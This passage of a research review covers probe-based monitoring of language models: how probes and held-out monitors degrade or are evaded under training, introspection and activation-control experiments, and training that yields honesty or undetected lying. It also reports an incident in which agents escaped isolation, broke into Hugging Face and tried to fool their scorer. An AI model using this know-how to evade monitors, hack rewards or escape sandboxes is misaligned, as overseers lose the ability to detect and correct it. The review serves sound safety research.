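An experiment could test the claim that hiding information from probes makes a model worse at its task. Researchers would give a model a task that requires concealment, penalise it when it is detected, and afterwards fit several new kinds of probe to its activations. If the model still did the task as well as before and none of the new probes could find the hidden information, the claim would be false for that task, unless the probes were too weak. If its performance fell as the information became harder to read, that would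 support the claim. If the new probes still worked, the result would be less informative, because the penalty may have been too small to make the model hide anything from them.

### Behaviour is an imperfect target too

Nanda wants researchers to find out when training on internals works, and thinks that calling it forbidden is an "isolated demand for rigor". He doesn't claim that developers should already do it with their most capable models. All training optimises an imperfect proxy for what developers want. Developers routinely train on behaviour, even though a model could learn to behave well only when it expects to be checked. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to accept behaviour as a training target but reject internals. Using internals might even make some goals easier to specify, such as doing the right thing for the right reason and not merely because someone is watching.

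Wehner and Fritz (2025) make a similar case for probes as training signals in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, but warn that a monitor may stop being reliable once it becomes a target. *Don’t you mean “the most conditionally forbidden technique?”* argues that ordinary training for harmlessness and honesty can also fail, by removing obvious bad behaviour but leaving the insidious kind in place.

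Nanda also explains why training against a probe need not turn into an attack on it. Training tends to produce whichever behaviour most easily improves the score, so if the model can also score well by being honest, the probe only has to be harder to defeat than honesty is to learn. An image attacker has no honest way to succeed, because a correctly classified image counts as a failure. Nanda says that CAFT, an earlier paper he worked on, gives some support to this idea. He expects training against probes to work best for shaping how a model generalises, for instance by discouraging reward hacking.

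His critics' best objection is that training on the activations leaves a developer with no deeper level to check for trouble, whereas a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought and then the activations. One commenter adds that companies tend to assume a useful method is safe until someone shows that it causes obfuscation, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

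Nanda replies that "internals" covers many things. If training ruins a linear probe, a more complex probe, a probe for a different concept, or an activation oracle (another AI tool for interpreting activations) might still work. He also says he doesn't yet trust any lie detector, so he isn't sure how much of an independent check developers would lose. That makes the loss smaller today, but it doesn't help someone who hopes to have a trustworthy detector later and keep it trustworthy.

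### Byrnes's separation of beliefs and desires

Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* proposes a system meant to avoid the conflict. The system, modelled on the brain, keeps beliefs and desires in separate parts. The belief part learns by predicting what will happen, while the desire part scores plans as good or bad and learns from reward. An interpretability tool reads the beliefs and helps set the reward, so its readings change the system's desires without directly changing the part it reads. Byrnes thinks human compassion works roughly like this, since merely believing that a distant friend is suffering can affect someone.

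A few days after publishing the post, Byrnes added a qualification. Suppose the system's beliefs already contain two deceptive plans, one that sets off the alarm and one that doesn't. The reward won't directly create the undetected plan, but if the system happens to try it, the reward will make it more common. A plan that only partly avoids the alarm could be a step toward one that avoids it fully. A probe whose score enters only the reward has much the same weakness.

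Byrnes thinks his design is worth studying but unproven, and it requires a separation that current language models don't have. Commenters suggest letting the tool's feedback update only the weights responsible for desires, but it isn't clear that a language model has such weights. His argument is a reason to doubt that all training on internals must fail, but it offers little reassurance about training today's models that way.

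### Keeping some monitors out of training

A compromise would allow developers to train on one proxy for good behaviour if they evaluate the model with sufficiently different ones. Probes seem well suited to this, since a developer can hold back probes that read other layers or were trained on other examples. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, says developers should keep some test and never train on it or anything "remotely similar".

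*Held-out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* (2026), from the research group Aether, tests whether different monitors stay independent. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on programming problems where it could cheat by writing the answer to a visible test into its code. They deducted points when a chosen monitor flagged its work as suspicious. They used a weaker and a stronger language model as monitors, each in one version that was given only the output and another that was also given the chain of thought. They also used two probes, which read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text. Any loss of accuracy in these probes must therefore come from changes in the text, not from representation drift.

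The researchers distinguish evasion from degradation. A model evades a monitor when its cheating gets lower suspicion scores than before. It degrades the monitor when the scores no longer separate cheating from honest work, which they measure with

d′ = (average score for cheating − average score for honest work) / standard deviation

If a monitor's average score falls from 0.9 to 0.6 for cheating and from 0.3 to 0.0 for honest work, with the same spread, the model has evaded any fixed threshold between 0.6 and 0.9, but d′ hasn't changed. The developer can repair this monitor by lowering its threshold. If both averages end up at 0.6, no threshold will separate cheating from honest work.

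Training against a probe degraded all the language-model monitors, perhaps more than it degraded the other probe. Training against the weaker language model also degraded the probes. Training against the stronger language model seemed to make most other monitors better at detecting cheating. In one run against the weaker monitor, the model learned to write hundreds of times that its code was perfect. Both probes dropped to chance, and the version of the stronger monitor that also read the chain of thought fell from an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.810 because honest answers now contained the same suspicious text.

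These results come from one model and one task, with a few dozen training runs and wide error bars, so the particular pairings may not hold elsewhere. But they do show that a developer can't assume two monitors are independent because one reads text and the other reads activations. *Held-out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* recommends having a specific reason, from theory or experiment, to expect that a held-out monitor will keep working. Checking the monitor several times during training would catch gradual degradation, but it is no longer held out if the developer keeps adjusting the training until it stops flagging problems.

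### Where the two views part

Both sides accept that a fixed probe fails against an attacker who has its gradient and can practise freely. They disagree about how closely an overseen model, or its training, resembles that attacker, which depends on facts that experiments can investigate:

- Can a model learn enough about its monitor, and control its own activations well enough, to evade it during a task without having practised? If so, much of the difference in the table disappears.
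- When a probe's score enters only the reward, does long training find undetected deception more often than it finds honesty? The answer may depend on how easily the model can do well honestly.
- Does hiding from newly fitted probes make a model worse at what it is hiding? If it doesn't, evading a probe is as cheap as evading an image detector.
- Do some monitors stay accurate when developers train against others, and can developers tell beforehand which ones will?

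## What the overseen system can learn about its monitor

An AI system's knowledge of its monitor partly determines how closely it resembles the attackers who broke the image detectors. The overseer controls much of what the system can learn. The table ranks five kinds of access by how much they reveal about the monitor.

| What the system has | Closest image attacker | What the overseer can do |
|---|---|---|
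| The monitor's parameters | Perfect knowledge | Store the monitor out of the system's reach and replace it after a leak |
| The monitor's score on each query | One who can query the detector but can't look inside it | Show no score or only a coarse one, and limit retries |
| A score that only enters the training reward | No close match | Keep other monitors out of training |
| General knowledge from published papers | Limited knowledge | Keep the probe's training examples, layer and threshold private |
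| Nothing | Zero knowledge | Test the monitor against strong attacks anyway |

Anyone with the parameters of a linear probe can calculate its score for any activations without querying the real monitor. A model in the middle of a task couldn't do much with those parameters, because it can't print out its own activations and run a search over them. An agent that can run code and has a copy of its own weights could do both, which would put it in much the same position as the image attackers.

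Scores reveal less than parameters, and the overseer can reduce what they reveal by making them coarser. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 carries at most 6.7 bits of information. A yes-or-no alarm carries at most one bit, and an alarm that goes off in 1% of cases carries about 0.08 bits on average. Coarse outputs therefore slow an attacker down, but they don't stop one who can retry without penalty, as Carlini's attack on AmI showed. The verdict is also hard to hide completely. If the overseer blocks every action the monitor flags, the agent can infer the verdict from the block. Reviewing alarms later reveals less, but some harmful actions will go through in the meantime.

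A monitor score used only in the training reward ranks lower because the model never sees it. That doesn't make it less dangerous, because training can still reinforce whatever the monitor misses. Held-out monitors are the main safeguard here, although the Aether experiments showed they can degrade too.

A model that has read papers about probes resembles the limited-knowledge attacker, but usually has less access. Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker on Metzen's detector the classifier. The equivalent for a language model would be a copy of its own weights, which a deployed model doesn't normally have. Keeping the weights from the model therefore also helps protect the monitor. Open-weight models lack this protection, since anyone can download the weights and train a probe on them.

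### A secret that others can rebuild

Kerckhoffs's principle allows a system to rely on a secret key, but a probe's weights make a poor key, even though the overseer can replace them. A nearly correct guess at a 128-bit cipher key is as useless as any other wrong guess, but an approximate copy of a detector is very useful to an attacker. This is why attacks built on substitute detectors often worked on the real ones. The attackers could build a substitute just by following the published method on similar data.

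The overseer of a language model can keep more of the method private and can also refit the probe whenever the model changes. Refitting sounds like changing the key, but it may leave the blind spots where they were. Take a toy model with two activations and a probe with weights (1, −2). For a text that produces the activations (3, 1), the weighted sum is 3 − 2 = 1. Now suppose further training doubles the first activation and adjusts the later layers to match. The text now produces (6, 1), and the old probe gives 4. A refitted probe with weights (0.5, −2) gives 3 − 2 = 1 again. The same holds for any invertible matrix A that changes the activations from h to Ah. There is always a set of refitted weights w′ for which

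w′·(Ah) = w·h

for every text. This refit repairs the damage from representation drift, but any text that got past the old probe also gets past the new one.

Real training usually changes both what a model computes and how it encodes it, so an attack prepared against the old probe should work less reliably after a refit, though how much less is an open question. New training examples are more likely to move the probe's blind spots, since some of those come from the examples. When Kale and Vishwanath added harmless look-alikes to their probes' training data, the errors changed a great deal, though not always for the better. Even a private probe may not be safe from a model that has had no exposure to it. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) cites work by McGuinness and colleagues in which a model trained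 to hide harmless concepts also evaded monitors it had not seen.

### Noticing an injected concept

A model with no outside information about its monitor would have to rely on what it can tell about its own activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this ability in Anthropic's Claude models by adding patterns that represent particular concepts to their activations. To get the pattern for "all caps", for example, he subtracted a model's activations on an ordinary prompt from its activations on a prompt in capital letters. He then told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into it, added the pattern at one layer, and asked whether it noticed anything.

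Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models Lindsey tested, detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time when he chose a suitable layer and strength. In his example, the model immediately reported something unusual, before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. Lindsey stresses that the models still usually fail and that injection is unlike anything they encounter in ordinary use. He also warns that they may make up the other details they report about the experience.

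Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open models, and measured separately how often the models noticed an injection and how often they named the injected concept. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of trials and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%, leaving out garbled and off-topic answers. Neither model named the right concept in more than 14% of trials at any layer. Three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", whatever the researchers had injected. Wrong guesses also came earlier in the answer than right ones. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to answer, it detected the injection about as often but mentioned the right concept much less. They conclude that the models can detect that something is off without identifying what it is.

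Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but the researchers checked this in only 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so the true false-alarm rates could still be nearly 10% and about 6%. Injection also made Qwen more likely to say yes to other questions. At many layers it was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself, and at one of the better settings it said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It said yes to the real question more often than that at the same setting, so a tendency to say yes doesn't explain the whole effect, but it makes 53.9% a generous estimate.

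*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, 2026) followed up by examining the internals of a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B. It found that the model answers "no" by default when asked about injected thoughts. Some internal features respond to disturbances in many different directions, and when active they suppress the features that produce the "no". Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which is consistent with the poor naming that Lederman and Mahowald observed.

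The ability to detect injections comes from the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, Gemma reported an injection in 42.3% of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. The finished model seems able to detect more injections than it normally reports. When Macar and colleagues removed its learned tendency to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Measurements on today's models in their normal state may therefore understate how well they could detect injections after a modest change in training.

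Other researchers doubt that these answers reflect access to activations. In the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) attributes the entire effect to a general shift towards answering "yes". *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that models couldn't reliably tell a change to their activations from a change to their text, so they may just be reacting to any irregularity. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), however, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues injected a concept during one turn of a conversation, stopped the injection, and then asked the models to pick the concept from a list of nine. The answers carried between 0.5 and 1.7 bits of information about the concept, out of about 3.2 for perfect answers, even though the written conversation was the same with and without the injection. Lederman and Mahowald object that the injection may simply make a model more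 likely to say the concept's word, without the model recognising anything about its own state.

Even on the most generous reading, this ability falls far short of what a model would need to evade a probe. Unlike an injection, a probe reads the activations without changing them, so it gives the model nothing to notice. A model that named every injected concept correctly still wouldn't know which layer a probe reads, what weights it uses or what its threshold is. It would also have to change its activations in the right direction while continuing its task.

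### Moving the score

Models have some control over their activations. Lindsey asked models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and found that the word showed up in their activations. When he told them *not* to think about it, it showed up less, but still more than if he had never mentioned it. According to Baldelli and colleagues, later work by Kowalski and colleagues found that models can reduce a concept to the level it would have had if it were never mentioned. Reducing a concept in this way is different from hiding one that the model needs for its task.

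Researchers have also shown models a score computed from their own activations, which is the second kind of access in the table. The setup resembles neurofeedback experiments, in which people learn to control a signal from their brain. Ji-An and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, gave models example sentences with labels taken from the models' activations, and found that the models could then produce activations matching a requested label. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, object that the models could have done this through their choice of words. If the high-scoring examples all describe kind acts, writing about another kind act will score well too. They made four models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns, guided only by the score, and found no reliable control.

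Baldelli and colleagues tested both explanations on larger sets of models and scores. In one experiment, five models wrote their own sentences to try to raise or lower scores, most of which the researchers had designed to be hard to guess from the text. After 20 turns, the best model had moved its own scores by an average of 24 points on a scale of roughly 100. But it could move other models' scores by similar amounts just by writing sentences for them, so it had probably learned which sentences move the scores. When the sentence was fixed, seven of ten models had no effect on their scores, and the other three moved theirs by between 0.4 and 1.8 points.

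They then used six probes trained to detect things like deception and immoral actions, and sentences with fixed wording that these probes flagged. None of the eight models tested learned to lower the score. One, Qwen3.5-27B, had an effect of about one point, which came from raising the score. Explaining what the monitor measured and suggesting a way to influence it didn't help. Three models mostly did worse with the explanation, and their scores rose when they were told to lower them. Letting the models reason first produced no lasting effect, although those results were noisy enough to hide an effect of a few points.

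This is the most direct evidence so far on whether a model can evade a probe by controlling its activations during a task, and it favours the overseer. But the models were small by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters, and had at most 20 turns to practise. A real agent also wouldn't be restricted to a fixed sentence. Overseers have good reason to withhold the monitor's scores, because an agent that could see them might learn which wordings score low, as the models did when they wrote their own sentences. It wouldn't need any insight into its activations to do this.

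The experiment also exposed a weakness in the probes unrelated to evasion. Their scores for the same sentence drifted by tens of points over a session, even when the feedback was random. Conversation length affected the scores far more than anything the models did on purpose.

### Agents that went looking for their scorer

Keeping a monitor secret matters more if the system it watches tries to learn about it. An incident in July 2026 shows that AI agents sometimes try to learn about an automated check. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, when some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

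About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the benchmark. They soon worked out how to produce the passing answer without doing the task, but they didn't think the scorer would accept it. They had concluded from the published ExploitGym paper that the scorer would also check the record of their actions to see how they got the answer. They spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to get around this check. METR judges that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out more about the scorer, not to steal answers.

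OpenAI hadn't implemented the check, so the agents could have cheated successfully from the start. Hundreds of agents were influenced by general knowledge from a paper, even though that knowledge was wrong in this case. At least 20% of the agents in METR's sample showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not the people running the test.

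The agents made little effort to disguise their written reasoning, although a scorer with the full record could have read that too. METR isn't sure why, but it offers one possible explanation: OpenAI tries not to train on its models' reasoning, so the agents may have learned in training that they didn't need to hide it from scorers. If that is right, a monitor that never affects a model's reward may attract less of the model's attention than one that does.

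The scorer was an automated marking system, not a probe, and the agents had to satisfy it to pass. They had less reason to care about a monitor that reports only to people, unless they expected its alarms to get them stopped. The sample also leaves out agents that never joined the message board, and much of METR's analysis had to be done by AI tools, which it describes as often unreliable. So we can't use the 20% figure to estimate how common this behaviour is among agents in general.

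It does show that an overseer can't assume agents will leave a checker alone just because nobody has told them about it. Keeping the monitor in separate storage may not be enough either. The agents found each other through a shared system meant only for installing software, and later gained administrator access to it. A monitor on the same infrastructure as the agents it watches could be exposed in the same way.

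## Does training against a monitor produce honesty or obfuscation?

A model can learn to evade its monitor without any information about it, because training reinforces whatever gets the most reward, including deception that the monitor misses. Several research groups have used probes to train language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some models became more honest, and others learned to evade the probe. Much of the difference depends on how directly training could act on the probe's score and on how much reward honest work received.

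### Four ways a run can end

Taufeeque and colleagues used a coding task on which models come to hardcode test answers, meaning that they write programs that return the outputs the tests expect without computing them. A probe for deception read the model's activations, and a high score reduced the reward. A run could end in four ways:

- Honest: the model doesn't hardcode the answers.
- Openly deceptive: the model hardcodes them, and the probe flags it.
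- Obfuscated policy: the model hardcodes them, but writes its answers in a way that the probe scores as harmless.
- Obfuscated activations: the model writes deceptive answers that would once have set off the probe, but its activations have changed and the probe no longer reacts.

Researchers need a copy of the model from before training to distinguish an obfuscated policy from obfuscated activations. Suppose the probe gave hardcoded answers a score of 0.9 before training and gives them 0.2 after. The researchers can feed the new answers to the old model and run the probe on its activations. If the score is 0.9 again, the text is as suspicious as before, so the trained model's activations must have changed. If it is 0.2, the new wording explains the drop.

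An obfuscated policy exploits a weakness that the probe had from the start, so a better probe or a careful reader of the text may still catch it. Obfuscated activations are more worrying because the change in the model's internals could also mislead other tools that researchers fitted to the old model.

### What a penalty in the reward can change

Reinforcement learning for language models usually follows a policy gradient, which makes high-reward answers more likely. This is the basis for Taufeeque and colleagues' argument that a penalty in the reward doesn't push the activations away from the probe. The reason is clear from an equation in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). In simplified form, if s is the probe's score for an answer y, and π(y) is the probability that the model writes y, then the gradient of the average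 score is

∇E[s] = E[s · ∇log π(y)] + E[∇s]

The first term changes how often the model writes each answer, and the second changes the score of a given answer by changing the activations behind it. A penalty in the reward uses only the first term, while a penalty in the loss that is backpropagated through the probe uses both.

Suppose a model lies in 40% of its answers, and the probe scores lies at 0.9 and honest answers at 0.1, for an average of 0.42. Training could lower the average to 0.1 by ending the lies, which the first term encourages, or by changing the activations until lies also score 0.1, which only the second term encourages. The second term resembles an image attacker's calculation. The first term doesn't guarantee honesty, because it also makes lies that already score 0.1 more common if they receive more reward than honest answers.

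Activations can also change without any pressure to evade the probe, because every update alters the model's weights. Taufeeque and colleagues found that this representation drift degraded probes even in runs without a penalty. They attribute the obfuscated activations in their experiments to drift, and say the penalty itself encouraged only obfuscated policies.

The experiments below use a probe's score in five ways, which give training different opportunities to evade the probe:

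| Use of the probe's score | Can training lower the score of an unchanged answer? | Does the model get feedback on its own new answers? |
|---|---|---|
| In the loss, with a gradient through the probe | Yes, directly | Yes, in reinforcement learning |
| In the reward, from the trained model's activations | Only as a side effect | Yes |
| In the reward, from a frozen copy's activations | No | Yes |
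| To drop flagged answers from training | Only as a side effect | Only on answers that pass |
| To label a fixed set of answers beforehand | No, the labels stay the same | No |

### With and without a gradient through the probe

Fel and colleagues compared several of these designs on the same task. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company that promotes this kind of training, so they have an interest in good results. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on a number puzzle called Countdown, which requires combining given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gives only an interval that contains the target. A file holds the exact number, but the model is told not to open it.

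Ordinary training raised the share of attempts in which the model opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. When the researchers subtracted a probe's score for forbidden actions from the reward, the model almost stopped opening the file, also within about ten updates. By the end of training, the model solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles without the file. Subtracting the score along a random direction in the activations did not have this effect.

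Opening a file leaves a record, so the change in behaviour was real. But the puzzle had a permitted shortcut, because the target was always the lowest number in the interval. A model that learned this pattern could get the full reward without cheating. The experiment therefore shows that a probe can steer training towards permitted behaviour that earns as much reward as cheating, but it didn't test what would happen if cheating earned much more.

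The effect carried over to chess puzzles, on which the models had no further training. The original model opened a forbidden file holding the best move in 30% of cases, and the model from ordinary Countdown training opened it in 99%. Models trained with a probe's score opened it in at most 0.4% of cases. They solved 48% to 60% of the puzzles honestly, or 71% if the score came from a frozen reader, compared with 26% for the original model. Freezing may not explain the higher figure, because the paper's results call the reader a frozen base model but its setup names Qwen3.6-35B, a larger model.

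Fel and colleagues then tested the original probe by replaying old Countdown transcripts through the trained models. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on bad cases and the accuracy on harmless ones. The probe scored 0.98 before training. Its score fell to 0.57, close to guessing, after training with a gradient through the probe, although the model had stopped cheating. The score stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 after training without that gradient. A newly fitted linear probe scored 0.97 to 0.98 in every case.

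The same pattern appeared in two other models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, trained to stop giving harmful answers. Both started with a harmfulness score of about 0.7 on a standard set of prompts. A penalty with a gradient through the probe cut this to 0.16 for one model and 0.19 for the other, but the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.64 and 0.52. A reward computed on a frozen copy cut harmfulness to 0.01 and left the AUROC at about 0.84. The frozen-copy models also refused more harmless requests, answering 80% and 86% of safe prompts, down from 98%. The researchers required at least 80% when choosing which version to report.

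These two designs differed in more than the gradient, but Fel and colleagues also isolated its effect by adding a gradient through a fixed probe to an otherwise unchanged frozen-copy design. The original probe's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.67 in one model and from 0.84 to 0.74 in the other. Each result comes from a single run, but both agree with Countdown and with the theory.

### A penalty that failed without a gradient

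*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) is harder to reconcile with the theory. Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on programming problems, with ten runs of each design. A program earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling. The model could cheat by replacing the function that ran the tests. It lost 3 points for each answer the monitor flagged.

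When the monitor was a probe trained on other datasets, most runs still ended in cheating. The model first exploited errors the probe already made. Once cheating was common, the model's activations also shifted so that the probe gave the same text a lower score. Wong and colleagues conclude that an ordinary reward penalty is enough to cause this shift, contrary to what Taufeeque and colleagues found.

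General drift from training doesn't seem to explain this shift in the activations. When the researchers dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them, the activations didn't shift in this way, although some runs still learned to cheat. Heavier penalties also went with larger shifts, but the correlation was only 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between runs.

The policy-gradient argument may still be right about the direct effect of each update. But updates that make some answers more likely also change weights that the activations depend on, and these side effects could add up over hundreds of updates. The argument is therefore a good reason to prefer a penalty without a gradient through the probe, but the probe could still stop working.

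Engels and Nanda work at Google DeepMind, so they have a stake in probes, and Nanda advocates research on this kind of training. The failed runs count against that position, so bias is less likely to explain them.

### Errors that a model can learn

To find out why the probe failed, Wong and colleagues compared it with artificial monitors that gave the right answer except in a fixed share of cases, chosen at random. A model can't learn to exploit random errors. Artificial monitors with accuracies of 70% and 90% did at least as well as real probes and language-model judges that had been equally or more accurate before training.

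A monitor that makes random errors can still make honesty the better strategy. A successful cheat earns 3.5 points, and a monitor that is right 90% of the time deducts 3 points in nine cases out of ten, so cheating earns 0.8 points on average. The model solves about 35% of the problems honestly, which earns 1.55 points on average, and false alarms reduce this by 0.3 to 1.25. On these assumptions, honesty earns more whenever the monitor's accuracy is above about 83%. But if the model can find a form of cheating that the monitor always misses, that form earns the full 3.5 points, however accurate the monitor was on average before training.

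Accuracy before training is therefore as poor a guide as the image detectors' scores on fixed attacks were.

Wong and colleagues also reduced cheating by replacing some of the hard problems with easier ones, which made it easier to succeed honestly. Without a monitor, 60% of runs ended in cheating, compared with 100% on the hard set. This supports Nanda's argument that defeating a probe only has to be harder than learning to be honest.

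The size of the penalty was difficult to choose because light penalties didn't prevent cheating, while heavy ones worked better but could dominate the reward. In the harshest design, which doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs degenerated into wrong answers that kept the probe's score low. Training the probe on examples of cheating from earlier runs suppressed the cheating much better. Yet in new runs, the activations shifted away from this probe about as much as they had from the original one, which a developer would have missed by looking only at the model's behaviour.

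Wong and colleagues then tried an improved design on two other tasks. It dropped answers the probe flagged, lowered the alarm threshold and used easier problems. In a medical chat task whose reward favoured agreement with patients, wrongful agreement fell by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without that flaw in the reward. In a task that rewarded detailed biographies, invented facts fell by only 9 points. The probe had caught 68% of the bad cases in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged as the model learned to invent facts. Using a strong language model as the judge cut invented facts by 86.2 points on the same task. Reading activations gave no advantage there because the falsehoods were visible in the text.

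### Probes on a frozen copy

A probe that reads a frozen copy of the model always gives the same text the same score, so the model being trained can't evade it by changing its activations alone. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) used this design to reduce false factual claims by Gemma-3-12B.

One pair of probes finds factual claims in the model's text and flags those that are probably false. The model can then keep, retract or correct each flagged claim. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and the reward combines these scores with ratings of whether the text is legible and on topic. These reward probes run on a frozen copy of the model during training.

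After 360 updates, the full system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Besides the trained model, the system includes probes that run during use and choose the best of 32 proposed corrections. The researchers attribute 10 percentage points of the reduction to the change in the model's own behaviour, 35 to inserting corrections into the text, which made later claims more accurate, and 13 to fixing individual claims. The same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced the original model's false claims by roughly 31%. Training against the probes therefore helped, but the 58% figure overstates how much more truthful it made the model.

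The model made as many factual claims as before, so it had not simply become vaguer. The reward probes also worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's, although the researchers checked this in only one training run. In a blog post about *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire says that changing behaviour proved "far easier than changing representations". That conclusion is too strong for this design, because the probes read the frozen copy, and the model could not have earned a better score by changing its own representations. The result does show that the representations didn't drift far by accident. Prasad and colleagues themselves say that further optimization might make evasion easier.

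The reward also gave the model no reason to invent facts. In Wong and colleagues' biography task, extra detail earned points even when it was false, and a probe barely helped. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but a reward that favours false claims is a much harder test for a monitor.

A model can also exploit a frozen-copy monitor through the wording of its answers. When Fel and colleagues extended their harmfulness training, the models began producing long moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which scored as harmless but weren't useful. In Aether's experiments on held-out monitors, repetitive text similarly reduced the performance of two frozen-copy probes to chance.

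### When an undetected lie pays best

Cundy and Gleave (2025) ran a harder test in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They openly rewarded lying to see whether a detector could overcome the incentive. They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, mainly the largest, on a dataset of about 65,000 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer is true and the other is contradicted by information in the prompt. In one example, the prompt says that a company's app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened.

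They imagine a developer with cheap reviewers, who prefer a lie when they don't recognize it, and expensive reviewers, who always recognize it. A linear probe on the original model's activations decides which lies the expensive reviewers see. An undetected lie is worth 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. The answer with more points in each pair is labelled as better, and a reward model learns from these labels. The language model is then trained against the reward model, without the probe.

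An undetected lie is worth 2, a detected lie −1, and a truthful answer 1. If the probe catches a share t of lies, an average lie is worth 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t, which is more than the truth only if t is below one third. When the probe caught 57% of lies, an average lie was worth only 0.29, so a model that couldn't tell which lies would get through should have become honest. Instead, the model learned to tell lies that the probe missed, and 93% of its answers were lies. When the probe caught 95% of lies, only 8% of the trained model's answers were lies. With the standard settings, trained models switched from mostly honest to mostly deceptive when the detection rate fell below around 70% to 75%.

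Nearly all the deceptive model's answers scored below the probe's alarm threshold, but many still scored well above the true answers in the dataset, so the model had not erased the signal. A lower threshold would have caught many of these answers but raised more false alarms. Developers who looked only at the number of alarms would have thought the model had become honest.

### KL regularization

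The other important setting in this study was KL regularization, which penalizes a model for moving too far from a reference model. Training maximizes

reward − β · D(π‖π₀)

Here π is the trained model, π₀ is the reference model and β is the strength of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities for the same answers differ.

Suppose the reference model lies in 1% of its answers and training could raise this to 50%. If we consider only whether an answer is a lie, the divergence is

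0.5 · ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.99) ≈ 1.61

If each undetected lie earns one point more than the truth, the additional lies raise the average reward by 0.49. Lying therefore raises the net reward when β is 0.1, where the penalty is about 0.16, but not when β is 1, where the penalty is 1.61.

In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, the strength of the KL regularization, β, had a large effect when the probe caught about 70% of lies. With β below 0.05, around 90% of the answers were undetected lies, and at very low values the answers all followed a single template. As β increased, the share of lies fell towards zero. β mattered much less when the probe caught about 91% of lies. Taufeeque and colleagues similarly got honest policies when both the KL regularization and the detector penalty were strong enough.

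KL regularization penalizes any large change from the reference model's behaviour, so it favours honesty only if the reference model is honest. Cundy and Gleave point out that the Llama models had already been through honesty training before the experiment. They also doubt that strong regularization is practical for the most advanced models, because developers of reasoning models have been using ever lower values of β.

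### Labels instead of practice

The same detector did much less harm when the model couldn't practise against it. Cundy and Gleave also trained models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses fixed pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. With realistic detection rates, fewer than 25% of the resulting models' answers were lies. They think the model learned the general preference for true answers but couldn't learn which lies would get past the detector. However, DPO generally produces somewhat less capable models than methods that let a model practise.

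Wehner and Fritz tested DPO as a way to reduce toxic language in Gemma-3-1B, which had no previous safety training. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 hostile comments, and either a probe or an ordinary text classifier chose the least and most toxic replies as a training pair. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14% with one probe and to 11% with the text classifier.

Surprisingly, probes that had played no part in training performed better after the model was trained with a probe (AUROC 0.938) than after it was trained with the text classifier (0.866). The gap was larger for newly fitted probes (0.926 versus 0.770). Wehner and Fritz suggest that a model trained on a probe's preferences has to keep the features that distinguish the preferred replies from the rejected ones.

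The evidence for this is thin. Wehner and Fritz ran each design once, and each toxicity rate comes from only 100 replies, so a difference of three percentage points could easily be chance. They also can't tell whether the model stopped processing toxic ideas or just stopped expressing them. Toxicity is easy to see in the text, unlike the deception that developers most want probes to find.

In their other experiment, they added the probe's score to the loss while training the model to imitate toxic comments. This barely reduced toxic replies, from 38% to 35%. The AUROC of the probe used in training fell from 0.974 to 0.942, but a new probe reached 0.973. The direct gradient did less damage than in Fel and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because training was short and the penalty had little effect on behaviour.

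### What a probe can still read

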